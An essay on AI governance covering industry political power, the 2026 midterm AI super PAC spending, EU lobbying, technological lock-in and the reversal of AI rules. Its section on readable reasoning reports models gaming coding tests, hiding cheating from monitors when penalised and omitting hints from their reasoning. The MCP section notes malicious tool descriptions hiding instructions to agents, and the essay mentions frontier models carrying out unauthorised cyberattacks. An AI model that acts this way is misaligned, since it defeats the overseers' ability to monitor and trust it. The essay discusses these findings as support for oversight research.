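Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the industry has a size of 10 today and doubles every year. It can block any law once it reaches 40, and policymakers know which law they need once it reaches 80. The industry could then block any law after two years, a year before policymakers know which one they need.

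Slowing the industry down doesn't help under these assumptions. If the industry doubles only every two years, it can block laws after four years, but policymakers don't know enough until year six, which is now two years too late. Slower growth helps only if some of the learning doesn't depend on growth. If laboratory tests alone would give the answer in three and a half years, policymakers in the slower case would have it six months before the industry could stop them. People who want to limit data centres or adoption to keep regulation possible are therefore relying on research that can go ahead without wider use. Callander thinks such research is limited in practice, because many effects on society appear only once people use the technology.

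Callander would rather weaken the link between size and political power. Legislators could create an AI agency, or give an existing one clear authority over AI, before the industry can prevent it. Opponents would then need 60 Senate votes to change the law behind the agency, which would give it some protection. Legislators could also keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and popular products, so that no single firm has everything it needs to win political fights. If measures like these meant that the industry could block laws only once it reached a size of 160, instead of 40, policymakers in the example would win by a year. Callander accepts that the industry might capture the agency instead.

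He cites the cryptocurrency industry as a recent warning, because it used the huge market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. He also asks how different finance would look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the lending abuses of the 2000s. That example also counts against him, because American banks were already very powerful when Congress created the agency in 2010, after a crisis had made the abuses impossible to ignore.

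### The fight over state laws

The industry's clearest request has been for *preemption*, meaning a federal law or policy that overrides state laws. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, the ban's supporters tried several other ways to achieve preemption.

| When | Who | Attempt | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress | New wording to stop enforcement of state AI laws | Not law |
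| December 2025 | President Trump | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | No court ruling yet |
| March 2026 | White House | Proposal that Congress pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Draft bill with a three-year override | Trahan wants to protect stronger state laws |
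| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |

A year of attempts to preempt state AI laws has not produced a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Republican lawmakers tried in November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and a bipartisan draft in June proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). Meanwhile, the states passed more AI laws, ABC News reported in June (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

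Pressure can still weaken a state law without an override. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

As written, the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws and their rules for companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the Act a federal minimum, which would override only weaker state laws.

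How hard these measures would be to undo depends on their form. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, but repealing a statute takes another statute, which Congress might not pass for a decade. The three-year limit in the June draft would have restored the states' powers automatically. A floor would close off the fewest options, because states could still set stricter rules. A permanent ceiling would keep them from learning which stricter rules work, and nobody could recover the lost years of experience.

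The industry's failure to get an override shows that it couldn't pass the law it wanted. Callander worries instead about its power to block laws, which is much easier in the American system. Congress still has no general law on advanced AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, put part of the blame on Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader in 2023 held nine private forums on AI that gave technology executives extraordinary access. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Congress passes few laws on anything, so the lack of an AI law is only weak evidence of the industry's strength.

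### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs spend most of the AI industry's political money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

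Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates from federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Stan's figures for the race add up to slightly more, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him.

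Bores lost even though his side spent more. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had defeated one author of an AI law without electing an opponent of such laws. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The money may have had more effect on politicians elsewhere, who now know that writing an AI law can bring an $8 million campaign against them. That effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that state legislators decided not to write.

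AI and crypto groups together spent $250 million on the midterms. The side the groups supported lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the next morning (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The groups had put $74.7 million behind losers and $28.3 million behind winners.

These totals reflect crypto spending more than AI spending. About $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto groups, including the $64 million they spent to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate from Ohio. Excluding that race, the groups spent roughly $28 million backing winners and $11 million backing losers. The AI networks' largest bet in a competitive general election was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups'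 direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had probably realised how unpopular AI had become.

Accounts of the groups' results differ. A spokesman for Fairshake, the largest crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. On the AI side, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported had lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

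Fairshake's figure exaggerates its influence, but supporting safe candidates still has some value, because the primary in a safe seat usually decides who goes to Congress. White's *Election results* shows that 72% of the two industries' $133.8 million in primary spending was on the winning side, though many of those candidates would have won anyway. The best test of what the money bought will be how the winners vote on AI bills in 2027 and 2028.

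The crypto industry's experience since Callander wrote shows how quickly this kind of power can weaken. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for ending Brown's Senate career, but in 2026 he won despite its money. In July 2025, however, Trump had signed the GENIUS Act, a law on digital currencies that much of the industry wanted, and Brown's victory doesn't repeal it. An industry may need power for only a year or two if it gets a lasting law passed in that time.

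### Whether voters can reopen the window

Callander names four things that turn an industry's market strength into political power: the number of votes it can deliver, public sympathy, money, and supporters who live where they can swing elections. In 2026 the AI industry had plenty of money but little of the other three. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Data centres are spread across many districts, which ought to help, but 76% of voters in an exit poll opposed one in their own community. Voters favoured restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

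In the same poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Callander's model relies on politicians being able to ignore voters who won't change their vote over an issue, and that was harder in 2026. Democrats won both chambers, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped them, though the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

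The industry's growth also produced opponents, which Callander leaves out. People who live near new data centres may object to them, and workers replaced by AI have a grievance. On this account, the time left for regulation shortens while few people are paying attention and lengthens when something goes wrong in public. The financial crisis lengthened it for banking, and AI incidents may be starting to do the same for AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) mentions frontier models that carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and Senator Chris Van Hollen cites recent cyber disruptions in his AI plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

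Lawsuits are another way to constrain an industry with a strong lobby, because a court can act without a majority in Congress. American tobacco companies had great political influence for decades, yet in 1998 state attorneys general got the largest of them to agree to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. Companies can use the courts too, as xAI did in Colorado.

There are good reasons not to rely on public anger to bring about regulation. Many voters are worried about electricity bills, water and jobs, and a politician could satisfy them with a law on data centres that did nothing about the safety of frontier models. Public attention also fades, while companies keep lobbying after the headlines stop. Waiting for an incident is a poor plan too, because the first very large one might do permanent harm.

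Even with public support, the new Congress can't do much alone. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), so they would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any law must also survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Senate Republicans. In September, NPR found lawmakers more willing to regulate, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect a quick result.

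Congress does not need the president's signature to investigate. From 3 January 2027 Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations Democrats have promised, including one into the chip company Nvidia. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen wants a joint one. These plans matter for Callander's race because legislators could get information that companies would otherwise withhold, without waiting for the industry to grow.

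### Companies that ask for rules

Parts of the industry want more regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. In Colorado, a network backed by Anthropic opposed a Republican congressman who then lost his seat. Callander hoped for a division like this, because rival companies that lobby against each other may reveal what they know about the technology's dangers. He also cites research he co-wrote, which suggests that market competition makes companies less willing to share such information. It isn't clear which effect is stronger in AI.

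Critics suspect that companies ask for rules that suit them. In *regulatory capture*, an industry's influence produces policy that benefits it at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the large platforms quickest to call for regulation often help write it and end up with rules that keep competitors out. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are quickly using up their money, not because of safety.

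Large companies might welcome some rules because compliance can take a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion but 10% for one that earns $50 million. A rule that applies only to the few companies training the most advanced models avoids most of this problem. Callander describes another form of capture, in which early leaders lobby for technical standards that fit their own products. Later entrants then have a reason to copy the leaders' methods even if other methods are better.

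We can't judge whether a rule is bad from a company's motives. Disclosure of safety tests may help the public even if Anthropic gains from it too, and a rule counts as capture only if the public loses. The more serious danger is a weak federal law that the industry helped write and that overrides stronger state laws. Legislators could then say they had dealt with AI, and people who wanted stricter rules would have to persuade them to take it up again.

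### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 although it had few leading AI companies. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, examined what businesses and other groups told the EU in its public consultations. Every type of group supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less worried about AI and wanted looser rules than other groups, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. That is roughly what Callander would expect, though the consultation responses don't show how much each group influenced the result.

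A very small industry had considerable influence over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, which developers adapt to many uses. The French company Mistral AI, then about seven months old, had lobbied against the binding rules. It had little revenue and few employees, and it mattered to France mostly because of national ambition, so market size may be a poor measure of an AI company's power. Negotiators still kept binding obligations in December, with stricter ones for the most capable models. The European Commission has since proposed postponing other parts of the law.

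### The next five years

The American record covers a single election cycle, in which most of the AI money went to races other than close general elections. It is good evidence that spending on this scale doesn't guarantee the industry the laws it wants, and that growth doesn't automatically make an industry popular. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the industry spent more. AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend slightly more than that every hour, on average, on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. If the companies came to think that a law threatened their survival, they could afford to spend a hundred times what the super PACs did.

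The AI industry's other sources of power could grow too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a single chatbot model, users protested and got it back within days. If tens of millions of workers and small businesses came to depend on AI, a proposal to restrict it might lead them to protest too, and to vote against politicians who supported it. Faster job losses would instead build support for restrictions. The midterms can't show which effect will be larger by 2031.

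Without a deal with Trump, or enough Republicans to override his veto, supporters of strict federal regulation will probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029. That is a short wait compared with the decades it took to remove lead from petrol, but a long one if the AI Futures Project is right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, because the companies would then only need the present stalemate to last another two years. Until 2029 the states are the most likely source of new binding rules, so agreeing to a federal override of state rules with no time limit would give up more than agreeing to anything else the industry has asked for.

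## Whether AI is locked into one technical path

Developers may know only one good way to build powerful AI, which would limit even a government that could pass any law it liked. Most leading models are *transformers*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer compares the words in a text with one another, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers. If another design proved safer, switching to it might be slow because chips, software and training methods have been developed around transformers. Economists use the term *path dependence* for cases where early choices, even accidental ones, shape which later choices are practical.

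### Typewriters and luck

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the keyboard the standard example of technological lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming. Remington took over the machine in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R so that salesmen could tap out TYPE WRITER from a single row. Engineers soon found ways to avoid jams altogether, and rivals sold a keyboard whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. At the start of the 1880s there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

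In the late 1880s, teachers taught touch typing on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then bought the keyboard that typists knew, and typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry had largely settled on QWERTY.

The economist Brian Arthur turned this kind of story into a model, which he circulated in 1983 in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and published in 1989. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with numbers. Two technologies, A and B, both improve as more people adopt them. Half the adopters prefer A. To them, A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and each gains 1 for every ten people who already have it. For the other half, the starting values are swapped. People arrive one at a time, in random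 order, and choose whichever is worth more to them.

At first, people choose according to their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A and B never recovers. Lock-in takes about 440 adopters on average. A lead of ten after the first 100 adopters can easily arise by chance, yet it raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. A's merit also matters. If its natural customers preferred it by 4 instead of 2, A would win about two-thirds of the time.

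In the model, a late correction is also expensive because the subsidy it requires grows with A's lead. When A leads by 80 adopters to 50, a subsidy of just over 1 each would bring B's natural customers back. At 200 to 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 13 each.

In a second version, everyone has the same tastes, and B starts out worse but improves faster. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A, and everyone after them does the same. The 91st adopter gets 19 from A, but would have got 31 from B if the first 90 had chosen B.

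### How often markets get stuck with something worse

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this literature, objected to both the example and the theory. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists covered the cost within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2–6% at most. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that Sholes's layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as anyone could have expected in 1873.

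Their theoretical objection is that someone can usually profit from fixing a bad choice. The owner of B, for example, could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price once it had improved. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis therefore separate mistakes that people could have avoided with what they knew from harmless habits and unforeseeable mistakes. They count only avoidable mistakes as market failures, and think these are very hard to demonstrate. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product in a 2009 laboratory experiment and found none.

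One critic had asked why a company with 3,000 typists wouldn't switch if a better keyboard existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this circular because it assumes that markets correct their mistakes, which is the point in dispute. He also asked why only one side should have to prove the size of the losses. Puffert thinks the two sides often talk past each other, because most cases that interest historians involve people who couldn't foresee which choice would turn out better.

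The critics make the stronger case about the size of the keyboard's cost, but their remedy is less reassuring for AI safety. The owner of B can recover the early discount only by selling something customers will later pay for. A design that protects bystanders may never earn that money back, even if everyone knows it is safer.

### The reactor from the submarine

The closest case in energy is the light-water nuclear reactor, which uses ordinary water and which the economist Robin Cowan studied in 1990. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) summarises Cowan's finding that heavy-water reactors, which use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen, initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the US Navy had chosen light water for its submarines, and companies that already knew the design adapted it for power stations. Other designs fell behind as engineers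 learned from building more light-water plants. France had working gas-cooled reactors but gave them up for light water in 1969.

Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors and sold its design abroad. South Korea and China bought some but continued to order mainly light-water reactors, which could mean that light water was good enough or that its head start had become too large. Nobody can tell which without knowing what heavy-water reactors would have cost after the same investment. In simulations from Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a market locks in sooner, and more often to an inferior technology, when technologies improve faster with use. AI improves very fast with use, so by this reasoning it is at more risk of lock-in than reactors were.

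### Why chips favour transformers

Computer gamers paid for the development of graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many similar calculations at once, much as the Navy paid for the development of reactors. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. The main ideas behind neural networks, the type of program used in today's AI models, date from the 1980s or earlier, but for decades they ran on chips that suited them poorly. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team matched this with two such cores and four GPUs.

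Transformers suit GPUs because they consist largely of matrix multiplication, and *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes their success to this fit. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. In the rival design that the paper proposes, the work only doubles. Having a rival design gives its inventors a reason to credit the transformer's success to luck. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) more cautiously notes that the "hardware lottery", in which designs win because they suit the available hardware, doesn't prove the losing designs were better. Those designs got less testing and refinement.

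A challenger is also at a disadvantage in software. Chips run fast only if engineers have written good *kernels*, small programs that each do one operation efficiently. Suppose a new design needs 30% fewer calculations than a transformer, but its kernels get only half as much useful work out of the chips. Training it then takes 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 times as long, and it looks like a failure. Developers have also spent years learning which training settings work for transformers, so they can't easily tell whether a disappointing rival is badly designed or badly tuned. The huge supply of written text favours models that learn by imitating it, and data-centre lenders would rather finance a design that already has customers.

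Newer hardware is reducing dependence on the usual data-centre chips but increasing dependence on transformers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, lists a growing set of alternatives to those chips from companies including AMD, Intel and Amazon. It also describes much research on chips built specially for transformers. *Atik* (2026) presents one, with separate controllers for matrix multiplication and for *attention*, the step that compares words. Earlier open designs such as Gemmini suited a wider range of networks. Dedicated attention circuits make transformers cheaper to run but do little for other networks.

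### How concentrated the research is

Many researchers have moved into language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts accepted papers at major AI conferences. At ACL, the leading conference on language, papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Across the conferences, large language models overtook reinforcement learning as the most common topic during 2024, and about 1,300 papers covered them in 2025.

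Counts like these measure what researchers write about, which can differ from the design they depend on. A paper testing a large language model built without a transformer would still raise the count. Wording can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that health research seemed to cover a narrower range of topics after 2022, but much of the effect disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Topics in physics and maths stayed about as varied as before, while computer science was concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

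*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds a shift away from improving architectures and towards reasoning, perception and interaction. This may mean that the field regards the architecture as settled, or that researchers go where progress is fastest and would return to architecture research if transformers stopped improving.

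Some evidence supports the second reading. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, published in late 2023, reads text in sequence and keeps a running summary instead of comparing all the words with one another, as attention does. AI21 Labs, Nvidia and Alibaba have since released models that replace many attention layers with similar layers that need less computation. These hybrids run on the same chips and keep some attention, so they are more like a gradual change to the current path than a move to another. Cheaper training also helps outsiders try new designs, but it makes the next transformer cheaper to train too.

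AI may reduce the software disadvantage. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) tested rival AI chips and found that poor software severely limits their usefulness. It suggests that language models could write the missing kernels in a fraction of the time human engineers need, which would weaken one of the main causes of lock-in. So far the established design has benefited as well. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better algorithms, sped up a kernel in Gemini's own training by 23%. Whether AI widens the search for alternatives will depend partly on what its owners use it to search for.

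### How quickly the field has changed before

| Change | Began | Mostly complete | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image recognition to deep neural networks | 2012 | 2014 | 2 years |
| Older neural networks for language to transformers | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years |
| Large language models become the top conference topic | 2022 | 2024 | 2 years |
| Training models to reason at length before answering | 2024 | 2025 | Under 1 year |
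| Neural networks from a well-known training method to suitable chips | 1986 | 2012 | 26 years |

The dates are rough judgements, and someone else might move most of them by a year. But the field has usually taken about two years to adopt a better method that ran on available chips, and far longer when it had to wait for the hardware. If a new design needed different chips, engineers might take two or three years to design and produce them, and owners would then replace their old servers over about six years. Five to ten years seems a fair guess for the whole change, or less if the new design were so much better that companies scrapped working equipment.

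In all these cases, developers moved to something that worked better. None of them shows how long the field would take to adopt a safer but slower design, which it might never do without a rule that applied to everyone.

Fast switching also has a cost. A field that can leave a bad path in two years can leave a good one as quickly.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This *chain of thought* lets a person or another AI system check what a model is planning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested this on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. Losing the reasoning would therefore mean missing eight times as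 many cases.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this an opportunity that developers could easily lose. They gave two reasons why it works at present. For hard tasks, a transformer needs to write down intermediate steps because it has nowhere else to keep them. And models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, because they learned from human text. They worried about several changes:

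- Training that rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning drift into shorthand that nobody understands.
- Training that penalises bad thoughts might teach models to hide them.
- New designs might reason in internal numbers and never produce words.

OpenAI's researchers had already found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. The third change exists as a prototype called Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in December 2024, in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing the next word.

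Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The questions were often easy enough for a model to use the hint without working through it in writing. In July 2025, Google DeepMind researchers found that on harder tasks, models had trouble hiding their aims from a monitor without a lot of help.

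In December 2025 OpenAI published broader tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and the amount of reinforcement learning used up to then hadn't made monitoring much harder. A developer could also get similar ability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, which is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Spending the extra money would help keep the choice of technical path open, but a company under pressure from competitors may decide against it.

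The window could be short here, since a developer can change its training between one model and the next. How long a change takes to reverse depends on what it was. A company that penalised bad thoughts by mistake could go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the later training, probably within months. If the whole industry adopted wordless reasoning because it was faster, no company could go back alone without falling behind. Readable reasoning could return, but whatever the models had done unobserved in the meantime might not be reversible. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results and take them into account before deployment. If developers did this, outsiders would at least find out that the chance to keep reasoning readable was disappearing.

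### Common protocols for agents

David's story best fits the shared standards that AI agents need for using tools and communicating with each other. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to databases and other software. Within five months, OpenAI and Google had both said they would support it. Google also published a separate protocol, Agent2Agent, for agents that work with each other. As more tools use a protocol, developers have more reason to build new tools for it.

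The first version of MCP didn't specify how a remote tool should check who was connecting to it. The maintainers added rules for this in March 2025 and revised them in June. In April, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool could hide instructions to the agent in its own description. Such problems are easy to fix while a protocol is young but harder later, as happened with email. Its basic protocol dates from 1982 and had no reliable way to confirm who had sent a message. Engineers added checks over the following decades, but Google and Yahoo didn't require bulk senders to use them until February 2024.

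Agent protocols may be easier to replace than email or keyboards. An agent can read the documentation for a new format and write a translator for it, which takes less effort than retraining typists on a new keyboard. Translators help less with security, because an attacker can look for the one tool that still accepts the old format. A missing safety feature, such as a record of which person authorised an agent's action, is therefore best added before thousands of organisations depend on the protocol without it.

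### When to steer early

Gans models whether governments should push research towards one of two competing technologies before they know whether either is harmful. Each technology suits some industries better than the other does. As in Callander's race, people learn about harm mainly through use. Suppose each technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. If half the industries use A and half use B for a while and nothing goes wrong, the chance falls to about 18% for both. If everyone uses A without trouble, A is known to be safe, but B's chance is still 30% because nobody has tried it.

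Gans finds that markets put too many researchers on whichever technology is ahead, because each researcher considers their own chance of success and ignores how switching affects everyone else's. That seems to support spreading research more evenly, but he also finds that when the leading technology turns out to be harmful, it can be better to put more researchers on it until its benefits outweigh its harm. Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value, and harm, if there is any, subtracts 12. Technology A has had one success and turns out to be harmful, so its value is 10 − 12 = −2. Another success would raise that to 20 − 12 = 8. A first success with technology B would be worth 10 minus its expected harm. If B has a 10% chance of being harmful, that is 8.8, and B should get more of the researchers. If it has a 30% chance, that is 6.4, and A should get more of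 them.

Gans therefore prefers rules that adjust to what people learn. Making companies pay for the harm they cause does at least as well as taxing a harmful technology, the tax does at least as well as banning its use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. This ranking holds as long as more research can make a harmful technology worth having. If the harm in the example were above 20, no improvement possible in Gans's model could justify using A, and the case for a ban would be much stronger.

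In Gans's model, researchers and companies can switch technologies freely, and Gans leaves irreversibility for later work. Switching costs strengthen the case for Collingridge's advice to act early by keeping more than one technology going. Suppose it costs 10 to keep a second technology going for five years. If the leading technology proves dangerous, moving to the second costs 20 if engineers have kept it going and 100 if they have to start again. Keeping it going would then save 80, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the leading technology proving dangerous is above 12.5%. Public grants and computing time for unusual designs would be a cheap way to keep alternatives going, and would restrict nobody.

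Preserving readable reasoning probably requires more than that. Liability, the tool Gans prefers, works only if a court can establish what an AI system did and why, and a developer that gives up readable reasoning removes some of the evidence the court would need. The harm might also be far larger than any company could pay for. These are good reasons to require developers to report on monitorability now, and perhaps to keep reasoning readable in their most capable models. The argument for requiring a particular architecture is much weaker, because nobody yet knows which one is safest.

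## Whether rules and pauses get reversed

People who resist early rules on AI, such as a requirement to keep models' reasoning readable, often argue that governments would never lift them. Several governments have adopted AI rules and then changed their minds, which is early evidence against this argument. The history of older technologies partly supports it, because some restrictions on them outlasted the reasons for them.

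### AI rules that governments took back

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting routine but hadn't finished it, so the reporting requirement ended too. The testing office that the department had set up alongside the order survived under a new name, CAISI, and was still testing models in 2026. Evidently the office, which had staff and a budget, was harder to abolish than the order, or more useful to the new administration.

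The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The heaviest ones, for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Under its proposal, the duties would start once the standards existed, and by December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which negotiators agreed on in May 2026. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring had already taken effect and stayed in place, as did the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

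Colorado's governor signed a broad law on AI discrimination on 17 May 2024, while saying he had reservations about it. After lobbying by business groups, legislators voted in August 2025 to delay its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before anyone had to comply with the law, they replaced it with a weaker one.

In all three cases, officials moved to undo the rule about 15 months after it was signed or came into force. The US order that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. These reversals are good evidence against the claim that AI rules are nearly impossible to remove, but weak evidence about rules that companies already follow. The EU and Colorado took back duties that hadn't started, so no company had built its business around complying and no compliance industry had grown up to defend the duties. By contrast, the rule behind cookie banners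 dates from 2009, and web users had complained about the banners for years before the Commission proposed cutting the rule back, on the same day it proposed postponing parts of the AI Act.

These three are also well known because governments reversed them. California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers is still in force, but it took effect less than a year ago.

The three reversals followed a change of administration, late standards and objections from businesses, not a discovery that AI was safer than people had thought. Keeping options open is valuable because it lets people act on new information, so a rule that politicians drop for unrelated reasons provides little of that value.

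### Older restraints

One successful pause in modern science concerned recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or put genes from tumour viruses into them. The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 people attended and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safety measures matched to the hazard. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as tests showed that the weakened laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab.

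Several things made this pause easy to end. The people who asked for it wanted to do the experiments themselves, had specified which ones they meant, and had asked for a meeting to decide what came next. Hardly any money depended on the result, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded only in 1976. But a pause that scientists didn't choose also ended quickly. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of this research at Harvard and MIT. A panel of local residents studied the question for months and recommended going ahead with extra precautions, and in February 1977 the council agreed.

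The EU stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in late 1998. No law created the halt, and it had no end date. In June 1999 five governments said they would block any approval until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. Those rules took full effect in April 2004. In May the Commission itself approved a GM sweetcorn for import because the governments were still deadlocked. The official halt had lasted about five and a half years.

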